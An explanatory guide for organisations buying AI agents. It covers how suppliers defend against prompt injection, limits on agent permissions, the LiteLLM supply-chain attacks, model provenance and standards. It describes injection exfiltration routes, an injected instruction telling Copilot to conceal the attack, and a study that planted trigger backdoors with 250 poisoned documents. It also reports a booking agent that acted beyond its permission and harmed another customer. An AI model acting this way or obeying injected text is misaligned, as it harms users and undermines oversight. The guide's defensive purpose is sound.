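Suppliers can easily overlook a route by which data can leave. Salesforce limited the websites from which its agent's answers could load images, but the list included a domain whose registration had expired, and researchers registered it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved addresses, but one of them was Anthropic's own file service, where an attacker could also have an account. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email the user without approval, and opening such an email could leak data. A customer should ask for a list of all such routes, including images, links, search queries and messages to the user's own inbox.

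### Defences that suppliers offer

Developers can train a model on examples of injected instructions so that it learns to ignore them. OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because of this training. The customer loses no features, but the model may sometimes ignore a document's instructions when the user wanted it to follow them. Training makes a successful attack less likely but does not limit the damage it could do, and the protection can change when the supplier replaces the model.

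Filters are separate programs that inspect text on its way in or out. An input filter is a cheap way to catch familiar attacks, though it adds some delay and blocks some harmless messages. But an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and OpenAI compares spotting a well-written attack to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. Willison considers a filter that stops 95% of attacks a failure by the standards of web security. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sent 20 versions would have a 64% chance of at least one success. Attackers also learn from their failures. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites earlier studies in which adaptive attackers got past 12 published defences and all eight of another set.

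Output filters have a narrower purpose. OpenAI's Safe Url checks whether a web request would send information from the conversation to a third party. If so, it blocks the request or shows the user what would be sent and asks for confirmation.

A supplier can separate trusted from untrusted text by putting markers around outside text and telling the model to treat it as data. This takes very little effort and makes attacks harder, but the model can still follow instructions in the marked text. A stricter approach keeps outside text away from the model that chooses the agent's actions, as in CaMeL, a 2025 design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich.

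Suppose an employee asks CaMeL to send the figures in a report to the finance team. One model writes a plan from that request alone, before the system opens the report. A second model, which has no tools, extracts the figures. Ordinary software carries out the plan, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every tool call against a policy. An instruction hidden in the report cannot add a recipient, though it could still make the second model return the wrong figures. The design is awkward for tasks where the next step depends on what a document says, such as working through a list of requests in an email.

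Limits on tools work even when an attack manipulates the model. OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can give refunds. The worker's employer expects some customers to lie, so its software caps the amount each worker can pay out. The drawback is that a customer with a genuine claim above the cap has to wait for someone else to handle it.

Asking a person to approve consequential actions can stop an attack that got past every other safeguard, but only if the person reads the request. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its programming tool approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic had an outside firm recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about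 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check, which Anthropic now uses by default in many accounts, blocked 89% of the same commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product. Still, the decline over a session looks like ordinary fatigue. Anthropic's users objected much more often when they saw a whole plan, rejecting 39% of them. A supplier should therefore rarely ask for approval, and should show exactly what will happen when it does. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to live systems.

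| Defence | Question to ask | An answer that shows it is in place |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Which model reads outside text, and do you test again when it changes? | The supplier names the version and gives results for this product. |
| Filters | What stops an attack that the filter misses? | The supplier names a limit that does not depend on recognising the attack. |
| Separation | Can the model that reads outside text call tools or change the plan? | "No. It returns data, and other software checks each tool call." |
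| Tool limits | Which limits still hold if the model obeys an attacker? | The supplier lists the limits and the systems that enforce them. |
| Human approval | Which actions wait for a person, and what does that person see? | The list is short, and the screen shows the recipient, content and amount. |

### Identity, permissions and limits for agents

An agent can cause harm without an attacker. *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (GovTech Review, August 2026) described an agent that a user had asked to book gym classes. It booked beyond the permitted dates and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. The user had approved neither action. Limiting an agent's permissions helps against its own mistakes as well as against prompt injection.

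The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving each agent its own identity with its own keys. If an agent uses an employee's login, the records cannot show which of them acted, and the customer cannot block the agent without also blocking the employee. But an agent with its own account may have more access than the person instructing it. The guidance gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked. A customer should ask whether the service checks both the agent's permissions and the user's before each action.

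Least privilege means giving an agent only the access its current task requires. An agent that drafts replies needs to read messages, but it may not need to delete them. Keys that expire when a task ends limit what a thief can do with a stolen one. If permissions are checked only when the agent starts, it may keep using access that an administrator has since withdrawn. David C passes on the rule that a model processing an outsider's text should have no more privileges than that outsider.

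An allow-list names the tools, versions and actions that an agent may use, and any other request fails. Value limits restrict what the agent can do with a permitted tool. A refund agent might have a limit of £50 per refund and £1,000 a day. It needs both limits because an attacker who can't obtain one large refund may request hundreds of small ones. The payment system, not the model's instructions, should enforce these limits.

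Agents that run code need a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts which files, programs and networks the code can reach. A sandbox prevents a lot of damage, but it does not stop permitted actions from being used for harmful purposes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox lets an agent send email, an injected instruction can still make the agent send confidential data in a plausible message. The customer should ask what code in the sandbox can reach, including any passwords or keys stored there.

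Staff also need a tested way to stop an agent. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's *Response to Consultation*, addressed to the Financial Stability Board, calls for staff to be able to pause an agent, revoke its access or move it to a safe state. The company publishes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents. A stop button may halt the model but not a payment it has already queued or another agent it has started. To check this, the customer could ask the supplier to start a long task, stop it halfway and show when the last action took place. The customer should also ask which completed actions the service can reverse.

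### Records of what an agent did

Many agents display their reasoning as they work, and a supplier may offer this text as an explanation of each decision. The text is weak evidence because the model generates it like any other output, and it may not match the steps that produced the action. An attacker can also inject an instruction to hide the attack, as in the EchoLeak email, which included an instruction for Copilot not to mention it. A record of the documents Copilot retrieved could still have shown the email.

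The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company recommends keeping records of what the agent received and retrieved, each tool call with its details and result, the identity and permissions used, and any human approval. Investigators can compare these with records from the bank or mail system that the agent contacted. The company would treat the model's explanations as an unverified supplement to these records. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends monitoring internal reasoning too, partly to flag differences between an agent's stated intentions and its actions. The two positions are compatible as long as nobody uses the explanations as proof of what the agent did.

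The software that carries out the tool calls should write the log, and the agent should have no permission to change it. In one of the Directorate's examples, a user asks an agent that installs security updates to also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them because its permissions allow it. The Directorate wants a person to review any request to delete such records. David C adds that failed tool calls deserve attention because attackers usually need several attempts to perfect an attack.

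Detailed logs create another copy of the customer's data, which may conflict with zero data retention. A customer can ask to receive the logs and store them itself, so it can investigate an incident without relying on the supplier's copy.

### How strict the limits should be

Architectural limits restrict what a system can do, whatever its model outputs. Their main advantage over filters is that they still work after an attacker has manipulated the model. They are also easier to check. If a payment system with a £50 refund limit rejects a refund of £51, it will do so however the request is worded, whereas a filter that stops a thousand attacks may still miss the next one.

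But strict limits make agents much less useful. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark of defences against prompt injection, found CaMeL the most effective overall, but CaMeL also reduced performance on ordinary tasks the most for four of the five models tested. The size of the reduction can vary enormously with the type of work. Progent, a system that restricts an agent's tool permissions, lowered performance on ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points in *AutoDojo*. In *INFUSE* (2026), which tested agents working at a command line, Progent cut usefulness by 64 to 75% for three of the four models measured, probably because it is much harder to list in advance every command a programmer's agent may need.

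*INFUSE* also found no clear security gain from Progent or from a control modelled on CaMeL, both of which the researchers had adapted to the command line. Of the defences added in that experiment, only a specially trained model measurably improved security. The researchers do not extend the result to every version of Progent or CaMeL, but it does show that a defence labelled architectural is not guaranteed to improve security. *AutoDojo*'s attacks also defeated some architectural defences, and were generally more successful against those that relied on a model's judgement while running.

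Better models may reduce the need for strict limits. In an outside evaluation that Anthropic commissioned, no attack succeeded against its newest models with the automated check enabled. Willison agrees that the check is better than constantly prompting users, but wants more independent confirmation. He doubts that any such check could detect a malicious software package when the command to install it looks routine.

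Strict limits therefore still seem justified where a single successful attack would be serious. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. That would rule out many of the agents now on sale, including most that read a company mailbox. A customer that wants such an agent anyway can divide the work between one agent that searches the web but has no access to private data and another that handles private data but cannot send it out. The first should pass on only simple values, such as a date or a price, because a free-form summary could carry an injected instruction to the second.

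## Questions about models, software and subcontractors

Limits on an agent work only if the software that enforces them is sound, and the supplier probably wrote only a small part of that software. The rest comes from model developers, cloud companies and publishers of free software packages. A mistake by any of them can expose the customer's data.

A subprocessor list covers only some of these parties, because it names the companies that receive the customer's data. A supplier may also run a free software package or an open-weight model (one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers learned in training) on its own machines. Their developers receive no data and so aren't on the list, even though the package or model processes everything the customer sends. Customers therefore need to ask about software and models as well as companies.

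### How a security scanner led to the LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is free software that lets a program call models from many companies in one standard way. Developers use it as a library inside their own programs or run it as a gateway, a server that passes on all of an organisation's AI requests. A gateway usually holds the access keys for every model the organisation pays for, which makes it attractive to thieves. Developers and automated systems install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week from the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python packages.

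BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) reports that a hacking group, TeamPCP, published a poisoned version of the security scanner Trivy on 19 March 2026. LiteLLM's release system ran Trivy to look for security flaws and did not fix which version to use. On 24 March the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI.

In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) describe what they believe happened next. Every step of LiteLLM's release system shared one environment, which also held long-lived credentials for publishing to PyPI, so the poisoned scanner could read them. The attackers used the stolen credential to upload their versions straight to PyPI. They did not change LiteLLM's public source code, so a customer who inspected it would have found nothing wrong.

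The first bad version, 1.82.7, ran its malware only when a program loaded the gateway component. The second, 1.82.8, included a file that Python runs every time it starts, so installing the package was enough to trigger the malware. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the malware searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other credentials, encrypted what it found, and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

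An engineer at FutureSearch, an AI research company, was using Cursor when a plug-in installed 77 packages, including a copy of LiteLLM that contained malware. A bug made the malware keep restarting itself until 11,000 processes had frozen the laptop. FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) reproduces the engineer's investigation with Claude Code, which at first classified the processes as harmless. Claude Code identified the malware at 11:40 UTC, and about 20 minutes later the engineer emailed PyPI and LiteLLM. Without the bug, the theft could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

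Published figures differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM says about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* (2026) gives 46 minutes and 46,996 downloads, while PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. LiteLLM's account is the best source for what went wrong inside its own systems, but its 40 minutes can't be right, because FutureSearch's engineer downloaded the malware from PyPI at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. The two download counts are compatible if FutureSearch's covers only the first 46 minutes. LiteLLM advises anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check for the bad versions, a window that covers even the longest estimate. Nobody knows how many organisations lost credentials, because one company's automated systems can download a package many times.

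Users who had locked LiteLLM to an older version were safe, as were users of its official gateway image. But FutureSearch found that 88% of the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted a malicious version.

LiteLLM tightened its release process after the March attack, but attackers compromised it again in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack to a master key that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file containing it and noted that the key needed revoking, but nobody revoked it. An attacker used the key on 10 October to gain control of all LiteLLM's code repositories, and on 21 October LiteLLM's own system published a malicious release. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted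 about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models stolen Amazon credentials could reach.

LiteLLM had security certificates in March, arranged through a compliance company called Delve, so a customer would have needed to ask more specific questions. The questions below would have exposed the weaknesses behind the two attacks. They are just as useful to ask a supplier that builds on LiteLLM or a similar package.

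| Question to ask | A sufficient answer | What happened at LiteLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Do you lock outside packages to exact versions, including the tools that test and build your software? | "Yes, with a fingerprint for each file. Someone reviews every update." | It had not locked its scanner. |
| Can a testing tool read the credentials you publish with? | "No. Publishing runs separately, with credentials that expire in minutes." | The scanner could read long-lived credentials. |
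| When a key leaks, who confirms that it no longer works? | "The security team tries the old key and records the result." | A leaked key worked for more than four months. |
| If a package turns out to be malicious, how soon can you tell us whether you installed it? | "The same day, including packages that other packages brought in." | Many users did not know they had LiteLLM. |

### What to ask about subprocessors

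A supplier that sends requests through LiteLLM's hosted service shares its customers' prompts with LiteLLM, so it should list LiteLLM as a subprocessor. It need not do so if it runs the same software on its own servers. Customers should ask whether the supplier runs each important component itself or uses a hosted service.

Besides each subprocessor's name and country, the customer needs to know what data the company can read, why it needs that data, and whether the customer can avoid using the company by turning off a feature. Cursor's list is better than most because it identifies the companies that can see code. The customer should also ask whether the list covers features that are optional or still in testing, and whether subprocessors must confirm that they have deleted the data when the supplier stops using them.

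Subprocessors have subcontractors too, such as an outside firm that provides support for a model developer's cloud host. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a supplier that handles personal data for a customer needs the customer's authorisation to use a subprocessor. The supplier must impose the same data protection duties on the subprocessor and remains liable to the customer if the subprocessor fails to meet them. The customer may still not know which companies are further down the chain. To find out, the customer can ask the supplier to trace a single request from start to finish and name every company that could read it.

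### Where a model comes from

A model's provenance is the record of who made it and what anyone has done to it since. Suppliers often fine-tune someone else's model, training it further on a smaller set of examples, and sell the result under their own brand. The fine-tuned model inherits most of its abilities and weaknesses from the original, or base, model. A customer should ask for the base model's exact name and version, and ask who altered it and who runs it now.

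For an open-weight model, the supplier should also be able to show that it is running the files the developer published. The Open Source Security Foundation, a Linux Foundation project, released version 1.0 of a tool for this in April 2025. The developer uses the tool to calculate a fingerprint of every file and sign the list of fingerprints. Before loading the model, the supplier's software recalculates the fingerprints and compares them with the signed list, and the check fails if even one weight has changed.

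Suppliers often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed files no longer match the developer's signature. Many people also publish their own compressed copies of popular models. A careful supplier checks the original files, compresses them itself and signs the result. It should also avoid model files in Python's older pickle format, because a pickle file can contain commands that run as soon as a program opens it. The newer safetensors format stores the weights without such commands.

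A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the file was safe to begin with. LiteLLM started signing its gateway images after the March attack, and in October its own system signed the malicious release. Customers should therefore ask who can trigger a signature and how many people have to approve it.

### Chinese models in American products

In November 2026 the US House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a report on American companies that build products on Chinese open-weight models. The committees found that these models are already common in the American economy but that "much of that use is hard to track" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Cursor's owner, Anysphere. These companies used the models for customer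 assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026).

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, as IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reported. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Airbnb and DoorDash told investigators that they had paid no Chinese developer and had no commercial agreement with one. A customer who looked only at invoices or subprocessor lists would not have found these models.

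The risk of data going to China, often buyers' first worry about a Chinese model, depends on who runs the model. The weights are a file of numbers and can't send data anywhere by themselves. According to IANS, the committees accept that user data is much less likely to go straight to China when the model runs on American servers. But a supplier that calls a Chinese developer's own API sends that developer every prompt. The same applies to models from any country, so the right question about data is who runs the model and where.

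Moving the weights to an American server does not change what the model learned in training. The House report warns that Chinese models can differ in behaviour and security in ways that ordinary evaluations may miss. If such a model controlled an agent, it could take harmful actions or write insecure code wherever it ran. A customer concerned about this should ask how the supplier tested the model and which limits would still hold if it behaved harmfully, and can also ask for a different model.

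The report is a political document by two Republican committee chairs, who compare the models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE and want the government to support American alternatives. Still, its evidence on dependence should interest any buyer. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Customers would want to know in advance how long their supplier would need to replace a model that a new law or their own policy ruled out.

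### Poisoned training data

A model can also pick up hidden behaviour without its developer knowing. In data poisoning, an attacker plants documents that the developer later collects for training. The model might then behave normally until a prompt contains a trigger phrase that only the attacker knows. Because developers train on enormous amounts of text, many people assumed an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of it.

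Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and elsewhere tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly and colleagues, 2025). They trained models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set, aiming to make the model produce gibberish whenever a made-up trigger word appeared. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger word, then random gibberish. The team also varied the amount of clean text for the two smaller sizes and trained every version three times, for a total of 72 models.

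The attack was unreliable with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. An attacker could write 250 web pages in an afternoon, and that many documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The experiment doesn't show how dangerous this is in practice. Making a model leak data or write insecure code on command may be harder than making it produce gibberish, which is only a nuisance. The largest model tested was much smaller than the leading commercial ones, and later safety training might weaken a planted behaviour. A real attacker would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters. But the results undermine the reassuring answer that a training set is too large for a few bad documents to matter.

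Most suppliers can't say much about a base model's training data, but they can answer questions about their own fine-tuning data. Outsiders may find that data easier to tamper with, for example through feedback buttons or uploaded documents. A customer should ask who can add examples to it and whether the supplier records which examples went into each version of the model. Without those records, the supplier couldn't remove bad examples and retrain. Testing is unlikely to find a trigger planted in the data if the testers have no reason to try it.

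### What an AI bill of materials can show

An AI bill of materials lists the models, datasets and software components inside an AI system. It extends the software bill of materials, an inventory that many software companies already produce, and is most useful when a component is compromised. In May 2026 attackers published malicious versions of more than 170 JavaScript packages and two Python packages, including Mistral's library for calling its models. Another *Security Update* from LiteLLM (2026) told users they were safe because LiteLLM does not use that library. A supplier with an accurate inventory can tell customers within minutes whether its product uses a compromised component.

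The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX comes from the Linux Foundation and added sections for AI models and datasets in version 3.0, released in 2024. CycloneDX comes from OWASP, a software security non-profit, and has covered models since version 1.5, released in 2023. A customer can load a supplier's file in either format into a scanning tool. Both formats have fields for a model's version, maker, training datasets and known limitations.

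Many of those fields are optional, and a file can be valid with most of them empty. If a supplier uses a closed model such as Claude or GPT, it doesn't know the full list of training datasets and may be able to give only a name and version. The supplier also writes the file itself, so the file is a form of self-assessment.

Even a complete bill of materials does not show how a component behaves. A poisoned model would have the same entry as a clean one. On the morning of 24 March, "LiteLLM 1.82.8" would have looked like a routine update. LiteLLM's own bill of materials might well have omitted Trivy, because it was a tool in the release system and not part of the finished product. The customer should ask whether the supplier's bill of materials includes such tools, and whether the supplier automatically generates a new bill with each release.

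### Detecting a substituted model

A supplier that promises one model could quietly serve a cheaper one, such as a smaller model or a heavily compressed copy. Asking the model to identify itself proves little, because models sometimes get their own names wrong and the supplier can set the answer in its standing instructions to the model.

Open-weight models allow a better test. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Gao, Liang and Guestrin ran the genuine weights themselves and sent the same prompts, several times each, to their own copy and to the service under test. Because answers from the same model usually vary by chance, they checked whether the two sets of answers differed more than chance would explain. With an average of ten samples per prompt, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting an altered model. In the summer of 2024, they tested 31 commercial endpoints, each one supplier's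 offering of one of Meta's Llama models. At 11 of them, the answers did not match those from Meta's published weights.

Compression or a software bug could cause a mismatch, so it does not prove that the supplier was dishonest. But a customer that had chosen a model for its published test results was getting something other than what was tested.

A supplier can deliberately make a model substitution much harder to detect. Cai and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that tests based on text alone are poor at detecting compressed copies and suppliers that send only some requests to the cheaper model. Comparing the probabilities a model assigns to each token is more sensitive, but many services do not reveal them. The researchers see more promise in hardware attestation, which could prove that a server had loaded particular weights.

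With a closed model, the customer has no genuine copy to compare with the supplier's service. It could compare the service with the developer's API, but the supplier's standing instructions would change the answers and make the comparison less reliable. It is more practical to ask the supplier to record the exact model version with every answer and to list the situations in which it switches models, as Cursor does for Claude Fable. These records still depend on the supplier's honesty, though a false record would be harder to excuse than a vague sales page. The contract should also require advance notice of model changes.

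### Why patching speed matters more

Third-party software packages need frequent security fixes. LiteLLM reported in its *June Townhall Updates* that it had fixed 24 vulnerabilities in four weeks, and its package may be one of hundreds inside a service.

Suppliers also have less time to install each fix. When developers publish a fix for an open-source package, anyone can use an AI model to find the flaw by comparing the old and new code. Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026), in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry*, write that they used to see attacks after they announced a flaw and now expect them as soon as they release the fix.

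On 6 October LiteLLM finished repairing a critical flaw that could let an outsider take over a gateway. It gave the fix privately to its paying customers, the only ones affected, and waited until 27 October to publish it. Building the private channel was easier for LiteLLM than making sure that every customer had heard about the fix and installed it, and the fix stayed private for a week longer than planned. A customer should ask whether its supplier receives private warnings of this kind and who acts on them at weekends.

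Software updates do not correct careless settings. For *Off Guard*, Shriki (2026) scanned roughly 3,000 LiteLLM gateways on the public internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no key.

Installing updates immediately can also be risky. PyPI recommends a "cooldown", in which a company waits, for example, three days before installing any new version, so that others have time to spot malware. That delay would have protected users from all three malicious LiteLLM releases, but it would also have left them exposed to any flaw that a genuine update fixed. PyPI therefore suggests letting security fixes skip the wait. Companies can also weaken their safeguards when they hurry to publish updates. Days before the October attack, LiteLLM had relaxed a rule that every release needed approval from a device in its office, because it wanted to release fixes more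 often. Jensen and Wang think the attacker could have removed the rule anyway.

The customer should ask for a patching deadline for each level of severity, because a promise to patch "promptly" is too vague to check. The deadlines should run from the day a fix becomes available and cover outside packages as well as the supplier's own code. For a service that the supplier hosts, 48 hours seems reasonable for a critical flaw that outsiders can reach or that attackers are already using, and two weeks for other serious flaws. If no fix exists yet, the supplier should commit to turning off or restricting access to the affected feature and telling the customer. It should also disclose how long its slowest critical repair of the past year took, since a flaw that stayed open for months might not show up in an average.

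## What the published AI security standards require

A supplier may answer questions about permissions, patching or poisoned data by naming a published standard it follows. How much this tells a customer depends on the document. Some of the best-known documents only describe attacks, and NIST has not yet published the parts of its series that would suit buyers of chatbots and agents.

### Requirements, recommendations and guidance

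In an ETSI standard, "shall" marks a requirement, which a supplier has to meet before it can claim to follow the standard. "Should" marks a recommendation, which a supplier can decline, preferably with a good reason, and still make the claim. ETSI bans the word "must" from its standards, except in direct quotations.

Guidance explains a problem and suggests ways to deal with it, but sets no requirements. A supplier that has read it and changed almost nothing can truthfully say that it took the guidance into account.

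Certifiers need requirements to decide whether a supplier passes. They can check whether a supplier has published a policy for reporting security flaws, as a standard might require, but almost any behaviour would satisfy advice to consider the risk of poisoned data. Somebody also has to decide how to check each requirement and who may issue certificates. ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI, and AIUC-1 both have certification schemes. A customer that sees a certificate for a guidance document should ask what the certifier examined.

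Even a "shall" applies only to suppliers that choose to follow the standard, unless a law or contract makes them do so.

### ETSI's 13 principles and 72 provisions

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) covers an AI system from the decision to build it until its operator shuts it down. The standard has 13 principles, grouped into five phases and divided into 72 numbered provisions. Of these provisions, 49 contain at least one "shall" and 23 contain only recommendations.

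| Phase | Principles | Provisions with a requirement | Recommendations only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure design | 1. Raise awareness of threats; 2. Design for security as well as function; 3. Evaluate threats and manage risks; 4. Enable human responsibility | 18 | 8 |
| Secure development | 5. Identify, track and protect assets; 6. Secure the infrastructure; 7. Secure the supply chain; 8. Document data, models and prompts; 9. Test and evaluate | 22 | 9 |
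| Secure deployment | 10. Communicate with users and others affected | 4 | 1 |
| Secure maintenance | 11. Maintain updates and patches; 12. Monitor the system's behaviour | 3 | 5 |
| Secure end of life | 13. Dispose of data and models properly | 2 | 0 |

The standard requires less once the service is running. An operator has to log what the system and its users do, but the standard only recommends analysing those logs for signs of an attack and retesting after a major update. A supplier could therefore meet the requirements and still miss an attack recorded in its own logs.

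The standard assigns most duties to three roles. Developers create or adapt a model or system. System operators deploy it and keep it running. Data custodians control the permissions and integrity of the data it uses. A software company that builds an email assistant on OpenAI's model is both a developer and a system operator. The customer that decides which mailboxes the assistant may read is a data custodian, although it may think of itself as only a buyer. ETSI recommends that developers verify that they have built in the security controls the data custodian specified, but the customer gains little from that check if it hasn't specified any.

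Customers can turn several provisions into good questions for a supplier. One of them, under principle 2, requires developers and operators to ensure that an AI system's permissions on other systems "are only provided as required for functionality and are risk assessed". The customer can ask, "Which permissions will the service have on our systems, which feature needs each one, and may we see your risk assessment?" A supplier that asks for full access to a mailbox to summarise messages will find this hard to answer well.

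Under principle 3, a developer that finds threats that "cannot be resolved by Developers" has to tell the operator, which has to tell the users. Customers can therefore ask suppliers, "Which security problems has your model developer told you it cannot fix, and what have you done to limit each one?" For any service built on a language model, an honest answer would include prompt injection. A supplier that reports no such problems either hasn't asked its model developer or isn't passing on what it heard.

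Principle 9 recommends using "independent security testers with technical skills relevant to their AI systems". Because this is a recommendation, a supplier that tests only with its own staff can still claim to follow the standard. ETSI also only recommends that developers share test findings with operators. A customer can ask, "Who outside your company tested this service, which attacks on the model did they try, and may we read the findings?"

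The supply chain provisions are stronger. A system operator that uses a poorly documented or poorly secured model has to justify the choice in writing, carry out a risk assessment, put safeguards in place and share its justification with users. Developers and operators also have to rerun evaluations on any released model they plan to use, rather than rely only on the model developer's published scores. A customer worried about an obscure open-weight model inside a product can ask for the written justification and the evaluation results.

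Some of the requirements are too broad to tell a customer much. Developers and operators must make sure that AI systems can "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but ETSI does not say how many attacks, of what kind, or how often the system may fail. Operators may also consider cost when choosing controls. Two suppliers could therefore both claim to follow the standard while offering very different protection. A companion document, ETSI TS 104 216, covers how to assess whether a system meets the provisions. A customer should ask for an assessment based on it that gives a result for each provision, because a one-line statement of compliance shows very little.

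### ISO/IEC 27090 as a guide to attacks

ISO/IEC (2026) published ISO/IEC 27090 on 14 October 2026, so few suppliers will have had time to make much use of it. Its scope is narrower than ETSI's, covering threats specific to AI systems, how to detect them and how to reduce the harm.

IsecT's *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), a page on a website about ISO's security standards, identifies at least a dozen threats, including familiar ones such as data poisoning and prompt injection. In an evasion attack, someone crafts an input that makes the model produce a wrong result, such as a malicious email that a spam filter lets through. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data, and model inversion means reconstructing information about that data from the model's outputs. Model stealing means copying the model, and output injection means using a model's output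 to attack the software that receives it.

The standard covers each threat in about a page, describing the attack, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. Another part covers how the mitigations interact, and an annex maps the attacks to stages of a system's life and to the assets they threaten.

Customers can use the same pattern in their own questions. A hospital concerned about model inversion, for example, could ask what the attack would look like against this service, which patient details it might expose, how the supplier would detect it, and what would limit the damage. Suppliers tend to have more to say about prevention than detection, so the answer about detection may be the most revealing.

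The guide mostly covers deliberate attacks from outside. According to IsecT, it largely leaves out design flaws, bugs, power failures and threats from insiders at the organisations that develop or use AI. It also leaves out misuse of AI against other people, such as a criminal using a chatbot to write malware. No attacker was involved when the agent booked gym classes beyond the permitted dates, so a supplier could work through all of ISO/IEC 27090 and give that kind of failure little thought.

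ISO describes ISO/IEC 27090 as guidance, and its formal scope is to provide information that helps organisations understand threats to AI systems, so nobody can fail an assessment against it. If a supplier says that it "uses ISO/IEC 27090", the customer should ask for the list of threats it considered and what it decided about each.

### NIST's Cyber AI Profile

NIST publishes a general Cybersecurity Framework, which many organisations use to plan their security. The current version lists 106 outcomes an organisation should aim for, grouped under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. A profile adapts the framework to a particular setting. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft of a profile for AI.

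The draft considers each outcome from three angles: Secure (protecting AI systems), Defend (using AI to improve security) and Thwart (resisting attackers who use AI). For each outcome and angle, it gives a priority from 1 (high) to 3 (foundational) and any considerations specific to AI. In many places it has only "standard cybersecurity practices apply", which means NIST found nothing about AI that called for separate advice.

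One of the 106 outcomes is that an organisation understands which outside services it depends on. Under Secure, this has the highest priority. The draft suggests that an organisation identify the business results that rely on AI, and that users learn to recognise and handle the system's mistakes. This is sensible advice for a customer's own security programme, but it would not help much in judging whether a supplier keeps tenants' documents separate.

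Megas and colleagues call setting the priorities "a subjective exercise" and expect organisations to adjust them. The profile is voluntary and was still unfinished in late 2026. The project's page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, lists working sessions in April and May 2026 but no later draft, and gives the status as "Reviewing Comments". The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told US federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", or SI. The profile still covers ordinary AI systems, including chatbots and spam filters.

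### NIST's control overlays

NIST's more detailed project adapts SP 800-53, its large catalogue of security and privacy controls. Few organisations need the whole catalogue, so NIST offers baselines, which are ready-made selections for systems where a failure would cause low, moderate or high harm. An overlay adjusts a baseline for a particular technology or situation. It can add or remove controls, change their wording, explain how to apply them, or fill in values the catalogue leaves open, such as how often to scan for flaws.

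NIST (2026) showed how this would work in an annotated outline issued in January. The outline keeps the least privilege control, which is already in the catalogue and the moderate baseline, and explains that for AI an organisation should set the minimum access rights for "users, services, models, and pipelines". The word "models" matters for anyone used to thinking only about staff accounts. Each control would also list the attacks it helps against, taken from NIST's catalogue of attacks on AI.

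The outline assumes that an organisation has already implemented the moderate baseline, and NIST asked readers whether that assumption was reasonable. A supplier that cites an overlay would therefore still have to show that its ordinary security is sound.

NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists five planned use cases:

1. Adapting and using generative AI, such as an assistant built on a language model.
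2. Using and fine-tuning predictive AI, which estimates outcomes from past data. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* gives résumé screening and credit decisions as examples.
3. Using a single AI agent.
4. Using several agents that work together.
5. Security controls for AI developers.

NIST renamed the COSAiS project COSIS on 20 October 2026, under the same executive order. Older documents use the old name, so customers may see both.

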